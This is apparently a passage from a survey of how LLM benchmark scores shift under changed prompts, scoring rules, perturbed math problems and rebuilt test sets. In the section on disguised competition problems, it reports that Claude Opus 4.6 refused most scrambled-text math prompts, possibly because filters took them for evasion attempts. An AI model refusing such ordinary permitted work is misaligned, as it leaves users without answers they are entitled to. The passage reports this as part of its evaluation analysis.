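To compare the three settings, Parupudi counted the items that a model got right under every variant of one setting while the other two stayed at the reference. On average, models got 75% of items right under the reference configuration, 60% under all six orders, 40% under all four prompts, and 31% under the reference and both likelihood configurations. They got 11% right under all 26 configurations. Parupudi concludes that scoring method matters most, and points out that it had the fewest variants and so the fewest chances to make a model miss an item.

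Much of this comes from the Gemma models, which did very badly under likelihood scoring. Gemma4-12b scored 28.4% with that method, the lowest score in the study and only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. A model's worst score caps the share of items it can get right under every variant. Across scoring methods, that share averaged 18% for the four Gemma models and 38% for the other eight. Across prompts, the other eight averaged 41%, so outside the Gemma family the two settings had about the same effect.

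Cloze scoring is also a different test, not a perturbation of the same one, because the model can't compare the options. A question that begins "Which of these planets" makes little sense without the list, and the right answer has to compete with wordings that are common in ordinary text.

In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) measured how much the two tasks differ. They took 88,910 questions from ten datasets and had a language model turn every option into a statement, such as "Venus takes the longest to turn once on its axis". They then ran 95 open models with 0.1 billion to 104 billion parameters. In one test, the models answered the multiple-choice questions in writing. In the other, the evaluators took the statement to which each model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

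Accuracy on written answers rose sharply with model size, and instruction training extended that improvement to smaller models. Accuracy on the statements rose slowly with size, and instruction training barely changed it. Small models often did better on the statements than in writing, while large models did much better in writing. In a preliminary check on 51 models, likelihood scoring with the options in view showed the same pattern as written answers. Whether the model sees the list of options therefore seems to matter more than whether the scoring uses probabilities.

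This helps explain how Mixtral could catch up with newer models that beat it easily in writing, but not why Gemma models' scores fell so close to the level of guessing. These models may depend more on the chat format used in their training, which a bare question lacks, but nobody has tested that on this grid.

### Answers the software cannot read

Generation scoring also has a weakness. Parupudi limited each model's output to eight tokens, and the software searched it for a standalone letter from A to D or a digit from 1 to 4. If it found neither, it marked the item wrong.

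A model that began its reply with "Venus has the longest rotation period" would get no credit, even though Venus is the right answer. The software also converts the text to capitals before searching, so the word "a" in "Venus is a planet" would count as choosing option A. Option A is Mercury in the original order, but it is Venus in one of the shuffled orders, where the same reply would be marked correct.

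An item can therefore be fragile because the model chose a different answer or because it gave the same answer in a form the software didn't recognise. Parupudi recorded and released counts of how often the software found no answer for each item, but the paper's analysis treats unreadable and wrong answers alike and leaves separating them to future work. Separating them would show how much of the drop with digit labels comes from the format of the replies. The distinction matters less for the likelihood configurations, which always produce an answer because one option always has the highest probability.

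Reading rules can change a score greatly. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a self-published book of measurements, Verma (2026) scored one fixed set of Qwen3-8B's answers to GSM8K mathematics problems. Taking the last number in each reply as the answer gave 90.4%, while a looser search for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. When replies were cut off after eight tokens, the model scored 0.08%, compared with 93.2% with a limit of 1,024. The eight-token limit is far less harmful in multiple choice, where a reply needs only a letter, but it still penalises any model that starts with a sentence.

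Verma also found that Qwen3-14B scored between 75.2% and 77.2% on 1,000 MMLU items under three sensible configurations, but 21.1% under a fourth, which looked for the answer letter at a place in the chat format where the model didn't reliably put it. A score below chance is a sign of a broken harness, and an evaluator should fix the harness before counting its results as legitimate.

### Letting a language model judge the answers

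If rigid rules for reading answers cause much of the instability, scoring with a model that can interpret the answers should reduce it. *Flaw or Artifact?* tested this in 2025 on seven models and six benchmarks, with 12 prompts per benchmark. For multiple-choice items, the prompts varied the instructions, the labels and the requested answer format. The researchers scored the models first by conventional methods and then with the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched.

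Spearman's correlation, which has the same range as tau, measures the agreement between rankings. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the rankings from different prompts rose from 0.31 under the conventional scoring to 0.92 under the alternative. These figures cover only four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.8, so an average of 0.92 means that most pairs of prompts produced the same order. Under the conventional scoring, changing the option labels from letters to numbers had completely reversed the order.

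That reversal resembles what Parupudi found with digits, and a judge may well have credited some of those answers. But the gain was smaller on other benchmarks. For the same four models, the correlation was 0.74 on OpenbookQA, another set of school science questions, and only 0.50 on GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. The paper's higher figures for these benchmarks also include three proprietary models.

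The multiple-choice comparison also changed two things at once, because the conventional method, likelihood scoring, applied a fixed rule to probabilities, while the judge read written answers. The mathematics benchmark MATH gives a cleaner comparison because both methods read written answers. A careful rule that recognises equivalent expressions gave a correlation of 0.96, as did the judge, so a good rule can evidently work as well as a judge when answers have a predictable form.

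Human graders checked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every prompt or wrong under every prompt, which the researchers cite as evidence of stability. Even with human grading, though, it was right under some prompts and wrong under others for more than a quarter of the questions overall and nearly half of those from GPQA.

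A judge is a language model with a prompt of its own, so its verdicts may depend on wording too. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items and gave each item two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. They also repeated each instruction unchanged, because a judge sometimes disagrees with itself on an identical prompt. Their measure is

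ΔJSS = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats

If a judge gives the same verdict on 90% of items after rewording and on 98% after a plain repeat, its ΔJSS is −0.08.

| Task for the judge | Average ΔJSS |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | −0.057 |
| Pick the better of two responses | −0.045 |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | −0.034 |

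Rewording reduced agreement on every task. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss of more than 0.02 as large enough to matter. Once they allowed for the similarity of models from the same developer, only the losses for coherence and truth were clearly larger than that. The five-point scale accounts for much of the coherence loss, which shrank to 0.074 when they grouped the ratings into high and low.

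Bellibatlu and colleagues present this as a reply to *Flaw or Artifact?*, since replacing a scoring rule with a judge may move the sensitivity to the judge. The reply only partly succeeds, because none of their tasks has the judge compare an answer with a known correct one, which is much easier than judging truth or coherence unaided. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, the judge agreed almost perfectly with human graders on multiple-choice answers, and replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge left the ARC-Challenge result nearly unchanged. The *JudgeSense* results are more worrying for benchmarks of open-ended writing, which have no answer key. The *JudgeSense* sample includes no OpenAI models, and the paper replaces an earlier version that the researchers withdrew because of faults in its items.

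### Shortening a benchmark

Running thousands of items is expensive, so researchers look for small subsets that give the same results. Ling, Lin and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on the subject in *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026). They report that on benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, fewer than 20% of the items can give a result close to that of the full set.

Many of these methods use item response theory, which comes from the design of school and psychological tests. A common version gives the probability that a model answers an item correctly as

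P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information that an item provides about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P). For a given a, it is greatest at P = 0.5, when the model is as likely to be right as wrong. An item that the model almost always gets right tells the evaluator little.

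This suggests why selecting informative items can also select fragile ones. If a model is almost equally likely to choose either of two options, a new label or a different order may be enough to change its answer. Very easy and very hard items are less sensitive to such changes, but they don't help to tell models apart, so the selection drops them.

Parupudi measured discrimination more simply, as the correlation between success on an item and a model's overall reference score. Across the 3,679 items, this measure had a correlation of 0.28 with the share of models for which an item was fragile. The 100 most discriminating items were fragile for 96% of models on average, compared with 85% for the whole set.

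The effect on rankings was modest. On the full set, four models came first under at least one configuration. That number rose to an average of 5.1 on 100 random items and to 5.7 on the 100 most discriminating items, so most of the increase comes from using fewer items. The selection of the most discriminating items is also partly arbitrary, because with only 12 models many items tie on discrimination, and tie-breaking filled 64 of the 100 places.

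Choosing test items at random can work about as well as more elaborate methods. Ling and colleagues note that methods based on older models' answers can lose their advantage when new models are much stronger. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), which also used 12 models, tested two ways of choosing items by the information they provide. Neither reliably beat random selection at recovering the full ranking.

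### Frontier models and reporting

Parupudi tested no proprietary frontier model and does not claim that one would show effects of this size. The grid covers only four-option questions without worked examples in the prompt, and the eight-token limit prevents models from reasoning before they answer. Parupudi accepts that choosing the 26 configurations required judgment. A reader who considers likelihood scoring unsuitable for chat models can remove two configurations, which leaves Gemma4-31b and Qwen3-14b as the only winners.

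Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) partly fill the gap in *Brittlebench* by testing Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both of which now have successors. They added typos, stray characters, extra text and paraphrases to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful change to spelling or spacing lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, although GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The worst paraphrase lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points. Letting Claude reason step by step raised its accuracy but only reduced its average loss from the worst spelling and spacing changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

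Among six open models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. A case counts even if only two neighbouring models swapped places, so this percentage is a poor measure of how far the rankings moved. Romanou and colleagues did not calculate the percentage for the two proprietary models, and they did not compare generation with likelihood scoring.

Parupudi recommends that evaluators publish a range of scores and the share of items a model gets right under every configuration. The range is useful, but the share can fall and never rise as evaluators add configurations, so it isn't comparable between evaluations with different numbers of them. Parupudi also recommends comparing two models on their shared robust items, which would make Mixtral-8x7b and Llama3.2-3b look equal even though one scored higher under all 26 configurations. Counting the configurations in which each model leads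 would make better use of the same data.

Two other recommendations are well supported. Evaluators should check a shortened benchmark under several configurations before relying on it, and they should describe the harness in full, starting with the scoring method. The results for digits and unreadable replies suggest that this description should also include the exact prompt, the length limit and the number of answers the software could not read.

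## Mathematics problems with changed names, numbers and wording

A model can gain marks on a multiple-choice test by luck or by favouring one answer position. Mathematics word problems avoid this because the model has to produce the answer itself. They are also easy to vary. A researcher can change the numbers and recompute the answer to get a new problem of the same kind.

GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) is the best-known set of such problems. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released it in 2021, with 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and each comes with a worked solution. By 2024 the leading models solved about 95% of them, but the problems had been public for three years, so contamination could account for part of that score. To investigate this, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, mostly at Apple,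 turned 100 of the test problems into templates and generated 50 variants from each, 5,000 in all (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024).

### One template and its variants

In one GSM8K problem, Sophie gets out toys for her nephew. She has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. The question is how many balls came in the tube.

The template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print has blanks for the name, the relative and the numbers. A program fills the blanks from a list of names and from set ranges of numbers. It keeps only combinations that meet the template's conditions, here that the four kinds of toy add up to the total. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025), which extends the templates to other languages, gives two variants of this problem:

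| Version | Blocks | Animals | Rings | Total | Bouncy balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Sophie) | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 62 − 48 = 14 |
| Variant (Winnie) | 72 | 47 | 29 | 215 | 215 − 148 = 67 |
| Variant in Spanish (Emma) | 74 | 37 | 30 | 215 | 215 − 141 = 74 |

The steps are the same each time, but both variants use larger numbers. Their answers fall outside the range of 85 to 200 in the printed template, so these variants apparently came from different ranges.

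A second set of problems, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. (A "no-op" is a computer instruction that does nothing.) In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

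### The results from 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 21 open models with up to 27 billion parameters and four models from OpenAI. Each prompt contained eight solved problems and asked the model to think step by step. All 25 models are now old, so their scores are of historical interest. The table shows the scores of six models.

| Model | 100 original problems | Variants | Variants with two more conditions | Variants with an irrelevant clause |
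|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing names and numbers lowered the average score of 22 of the 25 models, in most cases by less than 8 points. Changing only the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names.

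The added conditions were meant to make the problems harder. One template involves calculating the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The harder version adds a third rate after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10. Such a change is not a perturbation in the sense used here, and lower scores are expected.

The irrelevant clauses caused the largest falls. The widely quoted figure of "up to 65%" is for Phi-3-mini, which fell 65.7 percentage points, from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test set to 18.0%, and so lost more than three-quarters of its right answers. On the same comparison, o1-preview lost 17.5 points. One question gave current prices, mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before, and asked what the buyer should pay now. o1-preview wrongly cut every price by 10%.

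Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight solved variants of the same question before the version with the irrelevant clause. Some models barely improved, while others that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a great deal. The team hypothesised that language models of the time could not reason logically and instead reproduced steps from their training data. They defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, not recalling a known solution.

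Some of the published scores look wrong. In five cases, a plain model and its instruction-tuned version have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the variants, which is unlikely for two different models over 5,000 questions. For example, both versions of Llama3-8b score 74.6% on the variants, although the plain version scored 61% on the originals and the tuned version 74%. Plain Llama3-8b therefore seems to gain 13.6 points from the changes, while plain Gemma-7b seems to lose 24.4. Both figures probably reflect a copying error.

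### Whether the fall is larger than chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues split the variants into 50 sets of 100 items, with one variant of every template in each set, and remarked on how much a model's score differed between sets. For Phi-3.5-mini, the best and worst sets were about 15 points apart, but the spread was no wider than chance would produce. With 100 items and a true score of 82%, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the observed standard deviation was 3.4.

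Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this point in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), a reanalysis of the published scores. They also tested the average falls and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants than on the originals, while one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. ("Significantly" means that a difference this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the two sets were equally hard.) Two of these four results, for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, depend on the suspicious scores. When Ivanova and colleagues compared groups of seven models, they found weak evidence of a general fall.

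In an appendix to the revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their own statistical test, which found a significant fall for most models. The test compares the 50 scores on the variants with the score on the original questions, which it treats as exact. On that basis, Phi-3.5-mini's fall of 5.9 points is about 12 standard errors. But the score on the originals comes from just 100 questions, so it also has a standard error, about 3.2 points for this model. The fall is less than twice that. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but add that extensive statistical testing would contribute little to the paper's main focus.

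The critics treat each answer as random, with the same chance of success on every question. Mirzadeh and colleagues' main objection is that reasoning does not work this way. They give the example of a pupil who has mastered grade-school mathematics but not high-school mathematics. The pupil would score 50% on a test with equal parts of each, but would always get the same half right. In their view, changing the names in a problem should not affect whether a true reasoner solves it. They show that Gemma2-9b does not behave this way.

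This is a fair argument that the model is inconsistent, but it does not show that scores fall. When the names change, an inconsistent model could fail some problems it had solved and solve as many that it had failed. Mirzadeh and colleagues also grant that people make careless mistakes, but assume, without testing anyone, that such mistakes are very rare on problems this easy.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

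The pupil example shows a weakness in the coin-toss model, which ignores differences in difficulty between problems. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) used a method that accounts for these differences. They reran 20 of the 21 open models on the 100 original problems and the 5,000 variants, using the original prompt.

The 50 variants of one problem, like the translations of one problem in MGSM, are not independent evidence. A model that does not understand the pricing in the phone-call problem will probably fail most of its variants, whatever the numbers. If a model got all 50 variants right or all 50 wrong for every template, the 5,000 answers would carry no more information than 100 answers, one per template.

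A mixed model handles this by giving each template its own level of difficulty. In simplified form, the one used by Długosz and colleagues is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + uₜ + b·v

where p is the chance of a right answer, a is the overall level, uₜ is how much easier or harder template t is than average, and v is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. The number b captures what they wanted to know: whether a variant is harder than the original from the same template. For phi-2, the model with the largest fall, b corresponds to multiplying the odds of a right answer by 0.23. If phi-2 had an 80% chance on an original, its odds would be 4 to 1. On a variant they would be 0.92 to 1, which is a chance of 48%.

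To see how much b could vary by chance, the team drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and fitted the model again. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. They drew whole templates, so each template's variants stayed together.

Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The drop was statistically significant for eight models. However, 20 tests would produce about one false positive on average even if performance had not changed. After a correction for this, only phi-2's 20-point drop remained significant.

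That is much weaker evidence against each individual model than the original paper suggested. The other falls could still be real, because the test had only one original question per template and could easily miss a fall of 5 points. The 19 falls together suggest a small general decline, but they count for less than 19 independent results would, because the models are related to one another and answered the same questions.

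The re-evaluation also supports the suspicion about copied scores. Its results differ from the published ones by up to 27 points. Długosz and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to changes in model versions, but every difference of more than 11 points involves a plain model that has the same published score as its tuned version. Gemma-7b, which had apparently lost 24.4 points, scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants when re-evaluated.

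### Four other prompts

Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models with significant falls four new prompts. The first reworded the eight solved examples. The second also divided each solution into what is given, what to find and how to solve it. The other two asked for a short Python program, which the researchers ran to get the answer. One of these used a plain style and the other used the same three-part structure. The table gives the change from originals to variants in percentage points.

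| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | Structured | Program | Structured program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | −20.3 | −8.0 | −17.0 | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −7.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −4.4 | −2.9 |
| gemma-2b | −7.0 | −10.1 | +2.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| gemma-2-9b | −7.9 | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | −6.9 | −4.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −7.6 | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | +0.9 |
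| gemma-7b-it | −8.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −6.4 | −2.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | −8.5 | −0.3 | −5.8 | +2.4 | −2.9 |

The fall was not significant for the last five models in the table under any of the four new prompts. It remained significant for phi-2 under the two prompts without programs, for gemma-2b under the reworded prompt, and just barely for Phi-3.5-mini under the plain program prompt.

Under the program prompt, gemma-7b-it's score still fell by 6.4 points, even though the fall was no longer significant. Some shrinkage in the falls was likely with any second prompt, because the team had picked these eight models for their large falls under the first. Llama-3-8B's score on the original problems dropped from 55% to 21% with the new prompt, so it had much less room to fall on the variants.

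When a computer did the arithmetic, Phi-2 scored 63.0% on the original problems and 66.6% on the variants. It could evidently set up the changed problems about as well as the old ones, so its large drop in score under the original prompt came mostly from arithmetic errors.

### Larger numbers

Larger numbers probably made the arithmetic harder. According to the original paper, the range of numbers did not increase significantly, but Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found a clear shift towards larger ones. The share of numbers up to a given size differs between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points.

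The researchers measured the load on each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, so making a number ten times as large adds 1 to the load. The load is 5.1 for Sophie's problem, which uses 31, 8, 9 and 62, and 7.3 for Winnie's version, which uses 72, 47, 29 and 215.

Under the original prompt, a higher load was associated with lower accuracy for four of the eight models. After the team added the load to the mixed model, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four of the eight, but it remained significant for phi-2, gemma-2-9b, Mathstral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data, which is close to the original paper's explanation for all the models.

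Mirzadeh and colleagues had also checked the arithmetic in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found 98.9% of the equations correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a solution has four equations and any error makes the final answer wrong, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the model's score fell by 7.9. Arithmetic errors therefore seem to explain only part of Gemma2-9b-it's drop, though they explain most of phi-2's.

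Some researchers would not count an addition error as a failure of reasoning. Either way, larger numbers make a question harder, which matters for judging the benchmark because the variants were meant to match the originals in difficulty. To the extent that the variants are harder, lower scores on them are not evidence of memorised answers.

### The irrelevant clauses

Długosz and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, none of them OpenAI's, and did not test the added conditions or the irrelevant clauses. Their results therefore don't address the original paper's most striking finding, that models do worse when a problem includes an irrelevant clause. Ivanova and colleagues analysed that finding and found that all 25 models did significantly worse with such a clause. Chance cannot explain those falls, but some of the clauses may have been ambiguous.

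*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined that possibility with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. On the full set, scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed. On those, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which could be due to chance.

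One rejected clause said that three of a basketball player's baskets later turned out to be worth two points instead of three. That plausibly changes the total, and a model that adjusts for it has understood the question. The original set also had doubtful questions. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them. The official solution ignores the donation, though a reader could reasonably wonder why the question mentions it.

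Still, the filter may have removed too much. It also rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which a careful reader could ignore. The filter used a language model to classify clauses as ambiguous, so it may have removed the very clauses that mislead language models. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, it kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the two judges' agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The falls were indistinguishable from zero with either judge, which makes the result more convincing. Human judges would be better, and it would also help to test how many people subtract the small kiwis.

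The post shows that recent models can ignore a clearly irrelevant clause, but it doesn't show how GPT-4o would have done in 2024 on a filtered version of Apple's own questions, because nobody outside the company has been able to filter them.

### Competition problems in disguise

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took harder problems, from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics exams, and disguised their text in 13 ways without changing the names or numbers.

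| Type | What happens to the text |
|---|---|
| Substitution (3 ways) | "Not not" comes before some words, or terms change to their opposites or to forms such as "3(morning)", with a key in the prompt |
| Interleaving (3 ways) | A second problem alternates with the first by line, word or character |
| Reversal (3 ways) | The sentences, the words or the characters within each word come in reverse order |
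| Grid (4 ways) | The text runs in a zigzag, around a rectangle, or back and forth along rows or columns |

For example, reversing the words in "Sophie has 31 blocks" gives "blocks 31 has Sophie", and reversing the characters within each word gives "eihpoS sah 13 skcolb". In the second case, a model that restored the words but left the number as 13 would solve the wrong problem. Models had to recover the original problem and then solve it. The prompt included instructions for undoing each disguise except "not not", which needs no explanation.

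| Model | Average fall in accuracy over the 13 disguises |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B (open) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52%, mostly refusals |
| Nemotron-7B (open) | 53% |

The largest average fall among the open models was 54%, according to the abstract. Some disguises lowered scores much more than the average: Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0% when the text alternated between two problems, one character at a time. All the models did fairly well with the substitutions.

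The disguises leave the mathematics unchanged but make the whole task harder. Golikov and colleagues say that the difficulty stays constant and consider the disguises trivial for a person with pen, paper and the rule, but their paper includes no test of people. Reversing sentences might pass as a small change to the presentation, but interleaving characters adds a second task. A person would need some time to copy out the problem from alternating characters and could easily make a mistake. Models have a further handicap, because scrambling breaks familiar words into unusual tokens.

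### Refusing, decoding and solving

A model can fail a disguised problem by refusing to answer, by decoding it wrongly or by solving it wrongly. Ignoring lucky guesses, its score is

share answered × share of those decoded correctly × share of those solved

A model that answers half the prompts, decodes 96% of those and solves 95% of the decoded problems scores 46%. So does a model that answers every prompt, decodes 48% and solves 95% of the decoded problems. The two are equally good at mathematics, but the first refuses too often and the second is poor at decoding scrambled text.

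Golikov and colleagues counted refusals as errors, though their chart marks them separately. Claude Opus 4.6 refused most prompts that involved rearranged characters. The researchers suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions, but they could not check this. Counting refusals as errors makes sense for judging whether users get the answers they need, but it is misleading as a measure of mathematical ability. Evaluators should report both the share of refusals and the accuracy on the remaining problems, bearing in mind that the problems a model refuses may differ from the ones it answers.

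Decoding errors are harder to tell apart from solving errors, because the paper reports final answers and not how often each model recovered the original text. Evaluators could separate the two by asking models for the decoded problem and comparing it with the original. The existing results suggest that decoding is the main difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along rows, but 65% when it ran up and down columns. The mathematics was identical, so the extra failures must have started with reading the grid.

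Length limits also make the results harder to interpret. Golikov and colleagues stopped each answer at about 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens per answer on the rectangle disguise and got none right, so many of its attempts probably reached the limit.

Golikov and colleagues also tested models' reasoning without requiring them to decode scrambled text. They put several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open models, which ranged from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem than when they were given it alone, while the proprietary models were less affected. The researchers conclude that a model's work on earlier problems interferes with its work on later ones. This is a weakness in long tasks, separate from difficulty with scrambled text.

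Scores can also fall when the problems are translated. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* reports that Qwen3-8B solved 86.8% of the GSM-Symbolic variants in English, 59.4% in Hindi and 13.8% in Yoruba, which makes up about 0.001% of a large collection of web text. The model can do this mathematics in English, so its low score in Yoruba most likely comes from poor command of the language, but a pupil using it in Yoruba would still get wrong answers.

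### Where the matter stands

The evidence does not support the claim that new names and numbers expose a general inability to reason. Even in 2024, GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points on the variants. The models from early 2026 handled irrelevant clauses well once a filter had removed the ambiguous ones, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most competition problems even in altered form. All of these models now have successors. Smaller open models are less consistent, and their scores on the standard wording can be a poor guide to how they do on other versions of the same problems.

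None of this rules out contamination. A model that has seen the original problem may remember the steps and apply them to new numbers, so tests built from templates can fail to detect memorisation. Newly written problems in the style of GSM8K test for contamination more directly.

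## Test sets rebuilt from scratch

If developers have tuned their models to a benchmark, or the models have memorised it, scores should fall on a new test set made the same way. The most thorough attempt to make one used photographs and predates today's language models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two benchmarks in which a program has to name what a picture shows. Developers had competed on both for almost ten years, often adjusting their programs to score higher on the published test images.

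### ImageNet by the original recipe

ImageNet's makers searched the photo site Flickr for pictures in 1,000 categories and paid online workers to pick the ones that fit. Recht and colleagues did the same, with photos from a similar period and closely matching instructions. Each worker saw a grid of 48 photos and selected those that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers judged each photo, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency.

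The team also mixed some of the original test photos into the grids to measure how often workers selected them. They then sampled ten new photos per category, 10,000 in all, with a spread of selection frequencies similar to that of the original photos, and tested existing models on the new set.

| Model | Original score | New score | Fall, in points | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
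| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 11.9 | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 11.8 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

Scores fell by about 10 to 14 points, which Recht and colleagues equate to roughly five years of progress in the field. The models' ranking hardly changed. The model that had been fourth moved to first, but it had originally trailed the leader by only 0.4 points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.45 points for a score near 72% on 10,000 photos. On CIFAR-10, where the new test had 2,000 images, scores fell by 3 to 15 points and the ranking again stayed almost the same.

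### How every score can fall without changing the order

The new ImageNet scores lie close to a straight line:

new score = 1.11 × original score − 20.2

If three models scored 80%, 75% and 70% on the original test, the line predicts new scores of 68.6%, 63.1% and 57.5%. Each model loses 11 to 13 points, but the order is the same and the gaps grow from 5 points to about 5.6. Any rising line preserves the order, and one with a slope above 1 also widens the gaps. Real models' scores fall slightly above or below the line, so two models with very close original scores can swap places.

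The newest models' scores fell the least, which suggests that years of tuning to the old test images did not cause the drop. If tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out tuning having inflated every model's score by the same amount.

The researchers think the new photos were harder, and they showed how easily that can happen. When they chose the ten photos per category with the highest selection frequency (the share of workers who selected a photo), the average score was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. When they chose among photos that at least 70% of workers had selected, it was 3.2 points lower, and with the matched set it was 11.8 points lower. All three sets contained correctly labelled photos from the same source. But selection frequency can't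 be the whole explanation, because it averaged 0.73 in the matched set and 0.71 in the original test, so the new photos were no harder by the workers' judgment.

Recht and colleagues also sketch a model that would produce such a line, though they don't claim it is the true explanation. In this model, every image has a difficulty, every program has a single level of skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty. A harder test then lowers every score but keeps the programs in the same order, as long as both tests require the same skill.

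### GSM1k: new problems to match GSM8K

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI built a new test set to match GSM8K, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. Human writers each saw three GSM8K problems and, without help from language models, wrote new ones that needed a set number of steps. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded those where the answers differed. After this and a final audit, 1,375 of the 2,108 problems remained. The team then removed another 170 so that the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, leaving 1,205.

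They checked the match in three ways:

- Nineteen people saw sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one new, and tried to spot the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained only on data from before GSM8K existed, scored about the same on both.

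The timed test is the weakest of the three because, with 14 people solving about four problems each, it could easily miss a difference in difficulty of a few percentage points. But it gives no sign that the new problems were harder, and Claude models scored slightly higher on the new problems than on the old ones.

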